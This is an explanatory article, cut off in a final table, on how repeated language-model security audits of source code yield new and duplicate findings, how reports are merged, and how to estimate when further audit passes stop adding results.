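# Repeated language-model security audits: new findings, duplicates and diminishing returns

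## What is an audit pass, and how is saturation measured?

A security audit is a search through a program's code for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker do something the program's owners meant to prevent. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work by reading source code, tracing how data moves through it and reporting suspected flaws. A conventional code scanner returns the same list each time it runs on the same code, but a language model can repeat some findings and add new ones. New findings become rarer with repeated runs, until the audit reaches *saturation*, the state in which further runs of the same setup add almost nothing. An auditor needs to estimate how close the audit is to saturation to decide whether another run is worth paying for.

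### One pass, step by step

A *pass* is one complete run of an audit system over a fixed version of the code. The system consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that controls which code the model sees, which tools and instructions it gets, and how its output is checked. Passes with a different model or harness should be counted separately.

*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for auditing the firmware of roots of trust, the components that check a computer's other software as it starts up. In each pass, an agent (a model that works in a loop with tools such as code search) first surveys the project and summarises its design. A separate auditor for each source file then reads the file, looks up related code elsewhere and lists candidate flaws. A deduplicator merges candidates that share a cause, and a reviewer instructed to be sceptical rejects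 those that the code does not support. For each remaining candidate, another agent tries to write a test that triggers the flaw in unmodified code, and the reviewer checks the candidate again using the test and its output. On one target, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model, the average pass began with 30 candidates and ended with nine.

Other harnesses narrow the search before any model is involved. DeepSec, an open-source scanner, first picks out suspicious files by fast pattern matching. A model then investigates those files and re-checks its own claims in a separate session. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran DeepSec with 24 combinations of model and agent software in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* BugStone-E2E, the system in *The History Is the Detector* by Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), narrows the search further. It derives search rules from the fixes for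 past vulnerabilities, lists every place in the code that matches a rule, and drops the plainly harmless ones with a fixed filter. A model then judges each remaining place.

### Why an identical second pass differs

A language model generates text by repeatedly sampling at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different output. These differences compound in an agent, because an early guess determines which file the agent opens next and therefore what evidence it has later.

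Every step in BugStone-E2E before the model's judgment is deterministic, so repeated passes show how much the results vary because of the model alone. Wu and colleagues scanned one version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the small model gpt-5-mini. Each pass gave the model the same 8,115 locations in the same batches. The model flagged between 125 and 147 locations per pass and 243 distinct locations overall, but only 56 were flagged in all ten passes. There were 1,087 cases in which a pass did not flag a location that another pass had flagged. In 1,061 of these, the model examined the location and judged it harmless, and in the other 26 it abstained.

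Results also seem to vary between runs in looser harnesses. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three iterations of the same prompts on the same web plugins, though Gemini came close.

### Reports, findings and confirmed findings

A *report* is one claim of a vulnerability, as the model wrote it. A *finding* is a group of reports that a person or program has judged to describe the same flaw. The next section covers the rules for that judgment. A finding can be false, and it becomes a *confirmed finding* when evidence other than the reporting model's claim supports it.

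Announcements often blur these levels. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanner for open-source software sent an automated email to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. According to the project maintainer's account, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the subject line announced 45 security vulnerabilities. At that point they were only claims, and the scanner's analysis rated one medium and the rest low.

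Having the same model re-check its reports does not settle which ones are true, because it can reject true reports and keep false ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde re-examined 1,232 reports that models had explicitly rejected when re-checking their own work. Later review classed 680 of them as true and 541 as false. Many of the 680 repeated something the model had kept elsewhere in the same pass, so fewer flaws were lost than that number suggests. Summed over all passes, the models rejected 455 flaws that they had not otherwise kept, and retained 3,979 confirmed ones.

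A finding that every pass reports can still be false. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, a study from a company that sells a conventional scanner, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. In two of the projects, all 25 passes reported an SQL injection (hostile input that becomes part of a database command) where the company's scanner had reported none. In one project the models were probably right, and Tal and colleagues treat the case as a likely gap in their product. In the other, the function that looked like a database query only logged its input and returned an empty list, so no injection was possible.

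What counts as confirmation differs a good deal from study to study:

- Galea Curmi and Wilde use a source review by a model from a different family, followed by a proof of concept (a small program that triggers the flaw) in isolation.
- Wu and colleagues look for a signal at runtime, such as a crash or an error from a memory checker. Across 14 projects they had 2,933 findings and took 2,125 of them to the runtime stage. Of these, 644 produced a signal, and 62 met the strictest standard, for which a working exploit was necessary but not sufficient.
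- MacDonald and colleagues asked the project's maintainers to label findings without knowing which system had produced them. All 24 findings from three passes with Gemini 3.8 Flash held up, six of them only after adjudication.

Human labels are less reliable than they seem. In the *Mjolnir* study, maintainers agreed only 51% of the time before adjudication on the 56 findings that more than one of them labelled. They disagreed mainly over whether a missing safeguard counts as a vulnerability when nobody can exploit it on its own. A count of "confirmed" findings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the maintainers counted as a vulnerability.

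### The table of findings against passes

Every measurement of saturation starts from a table with one row for each finding, one column for each pass, and a mark wherever that pass reported that finding. Here is an invented example with four passes and six findings.

| Finding | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Passes that reported it (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | × | 4 |
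| B | × | × | × | × | 4 |
| C | × | | × | | 2 |
| D | | × | × | | 2 |
| E | | | × | | 1 |
| F | | | | × | 1 |

The *union* is the set of all distinct findings from the passes, and in this table it contains six. A *one-off finding* has exactly one mark. Q1 is the number of one-off findings, and Q2 is the number of findings with exactly two marks. Both are 2 here.

Behind each row stands a *detection probability*, the chance that one pass of this setup reports this flaw. The obvious estimate is *c* divided by the number of passes: 1 for A and B, 0.5 for C and D, 0.25 for E and F. With four passes these are crude. They also leave something out. A flaw with a true detection probability of 0.25 escapes all four passes with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, so for every two such flaws in the table there is roughly one more that has no row at all. (Whether the marks in the table can tell us how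 many rows are missing is the question of a later section.)

The detection probability depends on both the flaw and the whole setup, because a flaw has to get through every stage of the pass. The harness must show the model the right code, the model must notice the problem, and the checks must accept the finding. MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir once on firmware with 34 known bugs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the auditors found 18 of them, but the review stages then wrongly dismissed eight.

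How often a finding recurs across passes also varies widely from one finding to the next. In the study by Tal and colleagues, Claude reported 158 findings that the company's scanner had also reported, and 134 of them appeared in all five passes of their configuration. Of the 161 findings that the scanner lacked, 80 appeared only once.

### The accumulation curve

The *accumulation curve* plots the expected size of the union against the number of passes. Suppose there are *m* passes, and an auditor picks *k* of them at random. How many distinct findings should the auditor expect? If finding *i* has *cᵢ* marks, the answer is

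$$U(k)=\sum_{i}\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}\right]$$

The lower binomial, C(*m*, *k*), is the number of ways to choose *k* passes out of *m*. The upper one is the number of ways to choose all *k* from the passes that missed finding *i*, which is zero when fewer than *k* passes missed it. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen passes missed the finding, so one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one of them found it. Adding up these chances over all findings gives the expected union. Ecologists, who count species in repeated samples of a habitat, call this method rarefaction. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) applies it to the company names that language models mention when asked the same question many times.

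Take *k* = 2 in the invented table. There are six ways to choose two passes out of four. Findings A and B are in all of them and contribute 1 each. Two passes missed C, and just one of the six pairs consists of those two, so C contributes 5/6, and so does D. Three passes missed E, which makes three pairs without it, so E contributes 1/2, and so does F. The sum is 2 + 10/6 + 1 = 4.67. The whole curve looks like this:

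| Passes (*k*) | Expected union | Gain from the last pass added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 |

The curve's final gain is always Q1/*m*, here 2/4. If one of the *m* passes is removed at random, a finding disappears only if that pass alone reported it, so each one-off has a 1/*m* chance of disappearing.

That makes it easy to compare studies that publish only a few counts. Five Mjolnir passes with Gemini 3.8 Flash found 25 distinct issues, counted by approximate automatic matching on location, and 16 of them appeared in only one pass. The fifth pass therefore added 3.2 new issues on average (16/5), about 13% of the total, and the count was still rising steeply. The ten passes over Pillow found 243 locations, 55 of them in only one pass, so the tenth added 5.5 on average, or about 2%. Relative to its total, the Pillow count was rising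 much more slowly, though its locations were never checked at runtime.

### Why the order of the passes should not matter

A simpler plot would show the union after each pass, in the order the passes ran. For the invented table, the union would be 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no sign of slowing. If pass 3 had run first and pass 4 second, the same four passes with the same output would give 5, 6, 6, 6, and an auditor would conclude that two passes were enough. In the order 3, 1, 2, 4, they would give 5, 5, 5, 6, because passes 1 and 2 would add nothing and pass 4 would then add one finding. If the setup stays fixed and the passes are independent, their order is arbitrary, and averaging over every subset removes its effect.

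The order of the passes can have a large effect in real data. In the Pillow experiment, the number of locations that a pass reported and no other pass did ranged from one (passes seven and ten) to ten (pass five). Whichever pass comes last adds exactly the locations that only it reported. A plot in numbered order therefore ends with a gain of one location, while the average final gain over all orders is 5.5.

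Żatuchin found a similar gap over 50 questions with 15 calls each. In five of his six model configurations, between 43 and 46 of the questions had at least one company name that appeared in only one call, so the averaged curve was still rising for nearly all of them. Yet the call that finished last added a new name for only 9 to 11 questions. The two figures measure different things, and the second depends heavily on which call happened to finish last.

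The chronological plot is still useful if the provider swaps the model halfway through, because it would show a jump that the averaged curve would hide. Żatuchin points out that the averaged curve describes the calls already made, and that it can be read as a forecast only if the system stays reasonably stable.

Percentages taken from such a curve should also be read with care, because the curve always ends at the combined findings of the passes made, however many issues they missed. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that an average pass recovers 68–91% of what two passes of the same configuration find together. The lowest possible average is 50%, which occurs when the two passes have no findings in common.

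### What a flat curve means

A flat curve means that further passes with this setup would produce few new findings about this code. The code may still contain bugs, because a flaw that the setup has no chance of detecting never enters the table and so doesn't affect the curve.

Wu and colleagues could check this on Pillow because they had chosen an old version with 21 vulnerabilities that were later disclosed and fixed. Sixteen of these never reached the model. The harness failed to list 14 as candidates, eight of them because it had no rule for that class of weakness, and its filter removed the other two. Of the five that reached the model, a typical pass reported one and the ten passes together reported four. More passes could still find the fifth, but they could not find the other 16 without changes to the rules or the filter.

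A rising curve can also mislead, because false findings that appear only once raise it just as real ones do. A single pass that finds little is weaker evidence than either kind of curve. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reports that the first scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model found one low-severity problem. The email with 45 claims arrived about six months later, from a scanner whose exact model the maintainer did not know, and the code had also changed by then.

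## When do two reports describe the same vulnerability?

To draw an accumulation curve, someone first has to decide which reports describe the same vulnerability. In the Pillow experiment, Wu and colleagues hardly had to make this decision, because every pass judged the same fixed list of locations and a flagged location had the same label each time. Most audits have no such list. The model describes a suspected flaw in its own words, and in the next pass it may word the flaw differently, place it on another line, or include it in a report about something else.

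### One flaw, several ways to count it

Take an invented library website. Readers can view, renew and cancel loans on three pages, and all three pages call one shared function to fetch the loan record. That function never checks that the loan belongs to the reader who is asking. A fourth page exports a reader's borrowing history. It runs on separate code, which lacks a permission check of its own. Over several passes a model writes five reports, all of the type "missing permission check":

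| Report | Function named | File and line named | Defect behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| View page | view loan | loans, line 20 | shared loan lookup |
| View page again, in a later pass | view loan | loans, line 23 | shared loan lookup |
| Renewal page | renew loan | loans, line 48 | shared loan lookup |
| Cancellation page | cancel loan | loans, line 71 | shared loan lookup |
| Export page | export history | account, line 12 | export code |

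The number of findings depends on what two reports must share to count as one:

| What the reports must share | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability type | 1 |
| Enclosing function | 4 |
| File and line | 5 |
| Crash signature (a label for where and how the program failed) | no answer, because nothing crashes |
| Root cause, so that one fix removes both | 2 |

The library needs two repairs, one for the loan flaw and one for the export flaw. Matching reports by type misses the export flaw, matching by function counts the loan flaw three times, and matching by line counts it four times.

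The type rule merges more distinct flaws in a larger program. Galea Curmi and Wilde audited a production gateway, codenamed Conduit, that passes requests on to language-model providers. They sorted its 265 confirmed security flaws into 11 broad categories, the largest containing 68. The rule can also count one flaw as two, because the type labels overlap. Their prompt offers one label for missing or incorrect permission checks and another for database lookups that skip an ownership check, and the library's loan flaw fits both.

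Tal and colleagues used two of these rules in the same experiment. They matched a model's report to a finding from the company's scanner if the type was the same, regardless of location in the project. They counted reports without such a match as the same finding only if type, file and line all agreed. Most of the findings matched under the loose rule recurred in every pass, while about half of the unmatched findings, counted under the strict rule, appeared only once. Some of this gap may come from the difference in counting rules. If a model named a different line for the same vulnerability in each of five passes, it could produce five one-off findings under the strict rule but a single finding that recurred in every pass under the loose rule.

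The strict rule can't fully explain these results. Under the same rule, and in their Medium settings, Claude Opus 4.6 produced five unmatched findings, all of which recurred, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 60, of which 37 appeared only once.

The choice of unit also changes an audit's measured precision. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that checks several implementations of a protocol against properties from its specification. Its strict precision was 26.4% when each finding counted separately and 48.7% (19 of 39) when each root-cause group counted once. In 11 cases, two or more properties caught the same issue. Two properties each caught several issues, so merging alone would not have given the right count. An issue that appeared in more than one implementation counted as a separate group for each, which fits the one-fix rule because every codebase needs its own repair.

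Deciding what counts as "one fix" also takes judgment. The library could add a check to the shared function or to each of the three pages. It seems best to ask whether a single reasonable change would remove both flaws, whatever the maintainers actually do. Some cases are still hard to decide with this test. Galea Curmi and Wilde publish one anonymised finding in full, a missing check on where Conduit sends outgoing requests. The existing checks were scattered, and one outdated route skipped them. The recommended repair starts with a single check just before the request leaves, which suggests one root cause. But it also includes three further changes, and a stricter reviewer could treat some of those as fixes for separate flaws.

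### How the Conduit study merged written reports

The study ran each of its 24 setups twice, so a single flaw could turn up in dozens of wordings. Galea Curmi and Wilde call the matching of reports the hardest part of scaling their study. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the reports that each model had kept after re-checking its own work.
2. They split reports that bundled several flaws into single claims, and kept a link from each claim to its original report. In the library, "readers can see other people's loans and borrowing history" would become two claims.
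3. For each claim, a search by file, line, title and description retrieved possible matches among the existing findings.
4. A separate mapping pass assigned the claim to one of those findings or proposed a new one.
5. Reviewers went back over the ambiguous matches and audited the whole collection for missed merges and missed splits. Models did the reviewing where the boundary between two findings was in dispute, and further reviews against the source code settled other conflicts, such as severity.
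6. Each run received at most one credit per finding, however many reports it had written about it.

The search in step 3 avoids comparing every pair of the 1,091 findings in the final collection, which would take 594,595 comparisons. However, if the search fails to retrieve a true match, that match may never reach the mapping pass, and only the later audit can detect the omission.

Mapping each claim separately also avoids a problem with growing groups by similarity, which is that a group can end up covering unrelated flaws. A report on the view page might lead to adding a similar one on the renewal page, which might lead to adding one about renewal fees.

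Even here, two different rules determined what counted as the same vulnerability. The prompt for the models' self-check defines a duplicate as the same vulnerability at the same location in the same file, and explicitly excludes the same class of flaw elsewhere. The later mapping uses the one-fix rule. A model that followed the prompt would keep the library's three loan pages as three findings, which the mapping would then have to combine.

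Merging reports also affects which claims count as confirmed. A new finding enters the study's main results only after a proof of concept or other reproduction succeeds, but a claim matched to an existing finding relies on the evidence already recorded for that finding. If the match is wrong, an unproven claim counts as confirmed, and the flaw it described goes unrecorded.

Of the 1,091 findings, 841 are true, 243 are false and 7 are uncertain. Of the true findings, 265 are security flaws and 511 are ordinary defects, such as logic errors, from the 48 main runs. The remaining 65 came from other sources, including a companion experiment and reports that the models had rejected.

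The one-fix rule does not work for the 243 false findings, because a false report has no root cause to fix. Reviewers can only judge whether two false reports make the same mistaken claim, which is a vaguer test. They still have to decide, because the table includes false findings too.

### Merging crashes

Duplicate detection is older and better measured in *fuzzing*, a testing method that feeds a program many generated inputs and keeps those that make it crash. One bug can cause thousands of crashes. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems competed to find and patch vulnerabilities and to prove each one with an input that triggers it. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, one finalist's system broke down early, and its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability.

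All seven finalists removed duplicates by comparing details such as the inputs, the error messages or the *stack trace* (the function calls in progress when the program crashed). *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes FuzzingBrain, the system that came fourth. It labels each proof with a signature, which is the file and line where the program crashed. Proofs with the same signature count as duplicates. If the signatures differ, three different models compare the two crash reports, and the proofs count as duplicates if at least two of the models classify them that way.

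Voting helps if the models make different mistakes. If each of the three models were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But all three read the same crash reports, so a misleading trace is likely to cause the same error in each. Voting also can't separate reports that have already been merged because their signatures match. Two different bugs that crash on the same line of a shared helper function have the same signature, so their reports are merged without going to a vote.

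Four other finalists came close to applying the one-fix rule directly. They tested which patches stopped which proofs, then looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped them all. If the library had one proof for each of the four pages, a patch to the shared function would stop three and a patch to the export code would stop the fourth, so the smallest set would have two patches. A patch to the renewal page alone would stop only one proof. The method needs a limit on what counts as a patch, because switching off the whole website would stop all four proofs and make them look like one bug. Sheng and colleagues explain that the competition also required a patched program to pass its functional tests.

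### What clustering crash traces achieves

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) tests crash merging against a benchmark of known bugs. For each crash, the system gives a language model the full stack trace, the same trace without function arguments, and the report of a memory-error detector. The model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. GPTrace scales the three embeddings to equal length, adds them, and runs a clustering algorithm that groups crashes lying close together. It tries many settings for how close crashes must be to share a group, and from the best-scoring results it picks the one with the fewest clusters.

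Two measures capture the two ways of going wrong. Let *Lᵢ* be the crashes that really come from bug *i*, *Cⱼ* the crashes in cluster *j*, and *N* the number of crashes:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i |L_i\cap C_j| \qquad \text{inverse purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j |L_i\cap C_j|$$

Purity falls when a cluster mixes several bugs. Inverse purity falls when one bug's crashes spread over several clusters. Putting every crash in its own cluster gives perfect purity, and putting them all in one cluster gives perfect inverse purity, so neither means much alone. Herter and colleagues tested four methods on more than 300,000 crashes from 50 bugs in 14 test programs. They also counted, for each bug, the surplus clusters it produced and the other bugs that ended up in a cluster with it:

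| Method | Purity | Inverse purity | Surplus clusters per bug | Other bugs mixed in, per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 98% | 94% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Crashwalk (stack traces must be identical) | 98% | 69% | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| DeFault (compares which blocks of code ran) | 82% | 97% | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Igor (compares simplified graphs of the execution) | 78% | 83% | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Exact matching rarely confused two bugs but split them badly. On xmllint, a tool for checking XML files, it turned eight bugs into 825 clusters. GPTrace made 22. (The DeFault figures come from a version that Herter and colleagues wrote themselves, because its code was not public.)

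These percentages give every crash equal weight, so they overstate how well the clustering handles rare bugs. When the researchers left out some of the input data, GPTrace put all eight xmllint bugs into a single cluster, which is useless for telling them apart. Purity was still 79%, because one bug caused most of the crashes. The single cluster also scored higher than the 22 clusters on the combined measure of purity and inverse purity, by 74% to 68%. Saturation estimates depend heavily on findings that appear once or twice, and these have little effect on a score weighted by crashes.

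The benchmark's own labels also needed merging. There were 61, each meant to stand for one bug, but earlier researchers had found that some shared a root cause. Herter and colleagues merged those and dropped one ambiguous label, which left 54, and they could reproduce crashes for 50 of them.

### Why these methods stop where crashes stop

A stack trace records something that happened, in a format the software produces automatically. A written audit report contains a model's claim about what could happen, and the claim may be wrong. For many kinds of flaw, there is no crash to use as evidence instead. Wu and colleagues point out that memory errors often stop a program or trigger an error detector, but command injection, path traversal (reading files outside the intended folder) and unsafe handling of stored objects can look like normal operation. In the library example, the server just returns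 the loan record.

The embedding technique would work on written reports, since it only needs text, but the accuracy figures would not apply to them. Herter and colleagues set aside merging bug reports written by people as a "rather different" problem, and all their test programs were written in C or C++.

Patch testing carries over better because it doesn't require a crash, as long as some other observable signal shows that the exploit works. Wu and colleagues accept a patch only if the exploit fails on the patched program and works again once they undo the patch. In principle, an auditor could apply the patch for one finding, run the exploit for another, and merge the two findings if that exploit stopped working. This requires a working exploit for every report, and fewer than a quarter of the findings in the study by Wu and colleagues produced any signal at runtime.

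*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merges written claims before any crash exists, so it is closer to an ordinary audit. A model writes up each suspected flaw as a *suspicious point*, a structured note with the function's name, the type of flaw and a description. Models often invent exact line numbers, so the description locates the flaw by its place in the program's logic, such as a particular branch of a condition. These invented numbers are another reason not to match reports by line.

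Many agents work on overlapping code, so they can report the same flaw several times. A small, cheap model compares each new point with the stored ones by function, type and description. If it judges two to be the same, it combines their sources and keeps the higher confidence score. Over 40 test challenges, this reduced 1,277 points to 1,030, a cut of about a fifth. At one stage of one challenge, the count fell from 133 to 48, while in another it fell only from 487 to 465. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the model merged too much in the first case or too little in the second.

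The system counts its confirmed results by a different rule. FuzzingBrain V2 treats a place in the code *v* as vulnerable if and only if some input *i* makes the program *P* crash there every time:

$$v\in\mathcal{V}(P)\iff \exists i\ \forall\,\text{run}:\ \mathrm{loc}(\mathrm{crash}(\mathrm{exec}(P,i)))=v$$

This makes every vulnerability easy to verify. Taken literally, it also counts one defect that causes crashes in three places as three vulnerabilities, and it excludes the library's flaws.

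### How often do models merge reports wrongly?

There does not seem to be a published error rate for using models to merge written audit reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe the most thorough procedure, but they do not report how often its mapping step was wrong, and they did not test that step against human-labelled pairs.

When the researchers went back over the reports that models had rejected, review and proof left 84 groups of candidates for the confirmed list. An audit against the full collection then split the compound reports and compared the rest. Most matched existing findings, with repeats added to 55 of those findings and only 27 new ones identified. Because the groups were provisional, these figures don't give an error rate, but they suggest that a count taken before the audit could have been far too high.

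Results on related tasks are encouraging, but they don't measure how accurately a model can match reports of the same vulnerability. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), a model sorted 5,896 false warnings by cause, and a manual check of a sample found it was 87.76% accurate. Most of its mistakes involved warnings with several contributing causes. Reports that bundle several flaws may be hard to match for similar reasons, so the splitting step may be important.

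*Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement when models relabelled root-cause cases in five separate sessions, with a kappa of at least 0.95 (1 is complete agreement, and 0 is what chance would give). A single analyst drew up the catalogue they applied. The result shows that models can apply a given scheme consistently, but their labels could still be wrong. The study's limitations section lists a weakness in its automatic matching, which counts a hit when a finding names a file known to contain a vulnerability. An agent that never opened the file can therefore score a hit, and a later adjudication has to catch these cases.

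A simple, direct test would be to have several people apply the one-fix rule to a sample of report pairs and compare their verdicts with the model's. The sample would need to include pairs that the search did not retrieve, because the test would otherwise overlook duplicates that the search missed.

### How merging errors distort the curve

In the invented table of six findings from the previous section, E appeared only in pass 3 and F only in pass 4. If they are the same bug described in different words, the number of distinct findings falls from 6 to 5, the number found in only one pass falls from 2 to 0, and the expected gain from the fourth pass falls from 0.5 to 0. The audit would then have levelled off, even though it seemed to be still producing new findings.

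The opposite error can be harder to notice. Suppose that all six findings are different, but the merging step absorbs E into A, which every pass reported. The union again falls to 5, this time wrongly, and the expected final gain drops to 0.25. This table gives the expected union in each case:

| Passes | Six separate findings | E and F merged | E absorbed into A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
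| 2 | 4.67 | 4.5 | 4.17 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from the fourth pass | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Merging E and F leaves the average for a single pass unchanged because the two came from different passes. The error appears only when the passes are combined, so checking for duplicates within each pass would not reveal it. An auditor would see the same middle column if E and F were different bugs that had been wrongly merged, and so can't tell real saturation from over-merging by the curve alone.

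Missed duplicates can keep the count of distinct findings rising indefinitely, even when further passes find nothing new. Suppose that earlier passes have already found every flaw the setup can detect, that each further pass reports 20 of those flaws, and that the merging step fails to recognise one in 20 reports as a duplicate. Each further pass then adds one "new" finding on average, so the 5% error rate accounts for all of the apparent progress.

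Wrong merges may become more common as the list of findings grows, because each new flaw has more old ones to be confused with. If the search retrieves ten plausible matches for a new flaw, and the model has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance that the new flaw is merged into an old finding is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% (assuming the errors are independent). These merges flatten the curve of distinct findings while the setup is still finding new bugs.

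Herter and colleagues deliberately favour fewer clusters, reasoning that a bug hidden by a coarse cluster will probably come up again after developers fix the others. That makes sense when developers fix bugs between rounds of testing. But when repeated passes run over the same unchanged code, nobody removes the more prominent bug, and the hidden one can stay hidden throughout.

Confusing two bugs can also cut a search short. On one of the hard challenges that FuzzingBrain V2 failed, the system triggered a similar but shallower bug, and the process working on the challenge ended too early.

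One way to estimate how much matching errors affect the curve is to compute it twice, once with a strict rule and once with a loose one. In the five Mjolnir passes by MacDonald and colleagues, 16 of the 25 issues were reported in only one pass. If four of those 16 were really two flaws, each reported in two passes, there would be 23 issues, 12 of them reported in only one pass, and the average gain from the fifth pass would fall from 3.2 issues to 2.4. If all 16 paired up in this way, which is unlikely, 17 issues would remain and the fifth pass would have added nothing.

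## How quickly do identical passes stop producing new findings?

On Pillow, the Python image library, a second identical pass added about a quarter as many findings as the first, and the tenth pass still added a few. On root-of-trust firmware, the second pass added more than half as many as the first. The gap comes partly from differences in the code and the models, and partly from how the researchers set up the passes and what they counted as a finding. The Pillow experiment is the easiest to interpret because every pass judged the same fixed list of candidates.

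### Ten passes over Pillow

Wu and colleagues at IBM Research kept everything the same in each pass except the model's judgment. Every pass used one old version of Pillow, one snapshot of their search rules and one model, gpt-5-mini. The rules matched the same 30,594 locations in the code each time, and the filter removed the same 21,584. Removing duplicates left 8,115 candidates, which went to the model in the same 1,345 batches of about six. A candidate pairs a rule with a location, so several can point to the same location. A finding here is a location that the model judged vulnerable under at least one rule.

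The passes' similar totals make the scan look more reproducible than it is. The passes reported 138, 143, 131, 131, 133, 135, 132, 147, 128 and 125 locations, an average of 134 with a standard deviation of about 5%. But two passes had only about 102 locations in common on average, so roughly a quarter of each list was missing from the other.

This is the accumulation curve, averaged over every possible choice of passes:

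| Passes | Expected union | Share of the ten-pass union | Gain per added pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55.3% | 134 |
| 2 | 166 | 68% | 32 |
| 3 | 184 | 75.8% | 18 |
| 5 | 208 | 85.7% | about 12 (average of passes 4 and 5) |
| 9 | 237.5 | 98% | about 7 (average of passes 6 to 9) |
| 10 | 243 | 100% | 5.5 |

The third pass adds just over half as many new locations as the second, and the number added shrinks much more slowly after that. The first three passes find three quarters of all the locations reported in ten passes, and passes six to ten find the last seventh. The combined list is probably still incomplete, since Wu and colleagues estimate that this setup could report about 302 locations.

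The curve has this shape because some locations recur much more often than others. Of the 243 locations, 56 appeared in all ten passes, 55 appeared in only one, and the other 132 appeared in 5.5 passes on average. A typical pass therefore reported the 56 that always appeared, about 73 from the middle group, and five or six that no other pass reported. Since the first pass finds all 56 of the locations that appear every time, later passes can add only locations from the other two groups.

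### Where the variation came from

When a pass missed a location that another pass had flagged, the cause was a changed verdict in 97.6% of cases. But the model gave 93.1% of the 8,115 candidates the same verdict in all ten passes, even counting an abstention as a change. It judged only 509 candidates (6.3%) vulnerable in one pass and harmless in another.

These contested candidates were concentrated in 153 of the 1,345 batches. Wu and colleagues measured the correlation between verdicts on different candidates, where 1 means that two yes-or-no verdicts always agree and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.71 within a batch and −0.001 across batches, so a batch behaves partly like a single decision. Suppose a batch contains six calls in one file that all copy image data. If the model's early reasoning treats the size as already checked by another function, it will probably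 clear all six. In the next pass, it may not rely on that check and may flag all six.

This clustering makes single passes more erratic because new findings arrive in clumps. A pass that adds nothing is therefore weaker evidence of saturation than it would be if the model decided each location separately. The averaged curve is not biased, because the expected union adds up each finding's own chance of turning up. But the Pillow curve rests on less evidence than 509 separately decided candidates would provide, perhaps closer to 153 uncertain decisions. Wu and colleagues take the result as a reason to keep batches small, even when the candidates share a rule and a file.

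The number of "vulnerable" verdicts a location receives in a single pass helps predict whether it will recur. Of the locations that received more than one verdict in the same pass, because several candidates pointed to them, 73.0% appeared in all ten passes, compared with 15.8% of those that received only one. An auditor could use this to guess what a second pass would repeat without running it, although a recurring finding may still be false.

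### What ten passes did for the known vulnerabilities

Only five of the 21 known vulnerabilities in this version of Pillow reached the model. A typical pass reported one of them, and the ten passes together reported four.

Repeating the audit therefore raised the share of known vulnerabilities found from about 5% to 19%. The maximum was 24%, regardless of the number of passes.

The four vulnerabilities also seem to have recurred less often than the average finding. A typical pass recovered one of the four (25%), compared with 55% of all flagged locations. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest a risk in keeping only findings that appear in most passes. On Pillow, that rule would probably have discarded most of the vulnerabilities known to be real.

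The experiment can't show how many of the other flagged locations were real, because the passes stopped before any runtime check. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the extra findings from later passes as confirmed vulnerabilities. They also tested only one program, with one main configuration.

### A different harness on the same code

Wu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex security harness ten times on the same version of Pillow. Its passes had substantially less in common with one another than those of their own system, BugStone-E2E. They attribute the difference to how each harness divides up the reasoning.

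That explanation is plausible because the model makes only one narrow decision per candidate in BugStone-E2E, while an agent that explores a whole repository can also vary in which files it opens, what it follows up and when it stops. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The two systems report findings at different stages of their work, so Wu and colleagues treat the result as an observation about diversity and draw no conclusion about which system finds more. In their comparison on another program, the Codex harness ran with GPT-5.5, so a different model may also have contributed.

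If the explanation is right, the Pillow curve is a favourable case that shows how much a model's verdicts vary when the search stays the same.

### Five passes over ten small programs

Tal and colleagues used ten JavaScript projects small enough for a model to read in full, ranging from single-file snippets to a to-do application of about 380 lines with a database and file uploads. The company's conventional scanner supplied a reference list of 44 findings and reproduced it exactly in each of 50 runs. The five configurations of Claude made 250 passes in total, all with the same prompt. The models could read the project but not the reference list.

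Of the 158 findings that matched the reference list, 134 appeared in all five passes. Of the 161 that didn't match, 80 appeared in one pass, 24 in two, 23 in three, 12 in four and 22 in all five. (These totals count each configuration separately, so a flaw that three configurations reported counts three times.)

The distribution for the unmatched findings is complete enough to calculate their accumulation curve. One round here means that each configuration audits each project once:

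| Rounds | Expected union of unmatched findings | Gain from the last round |
|---|---|---|
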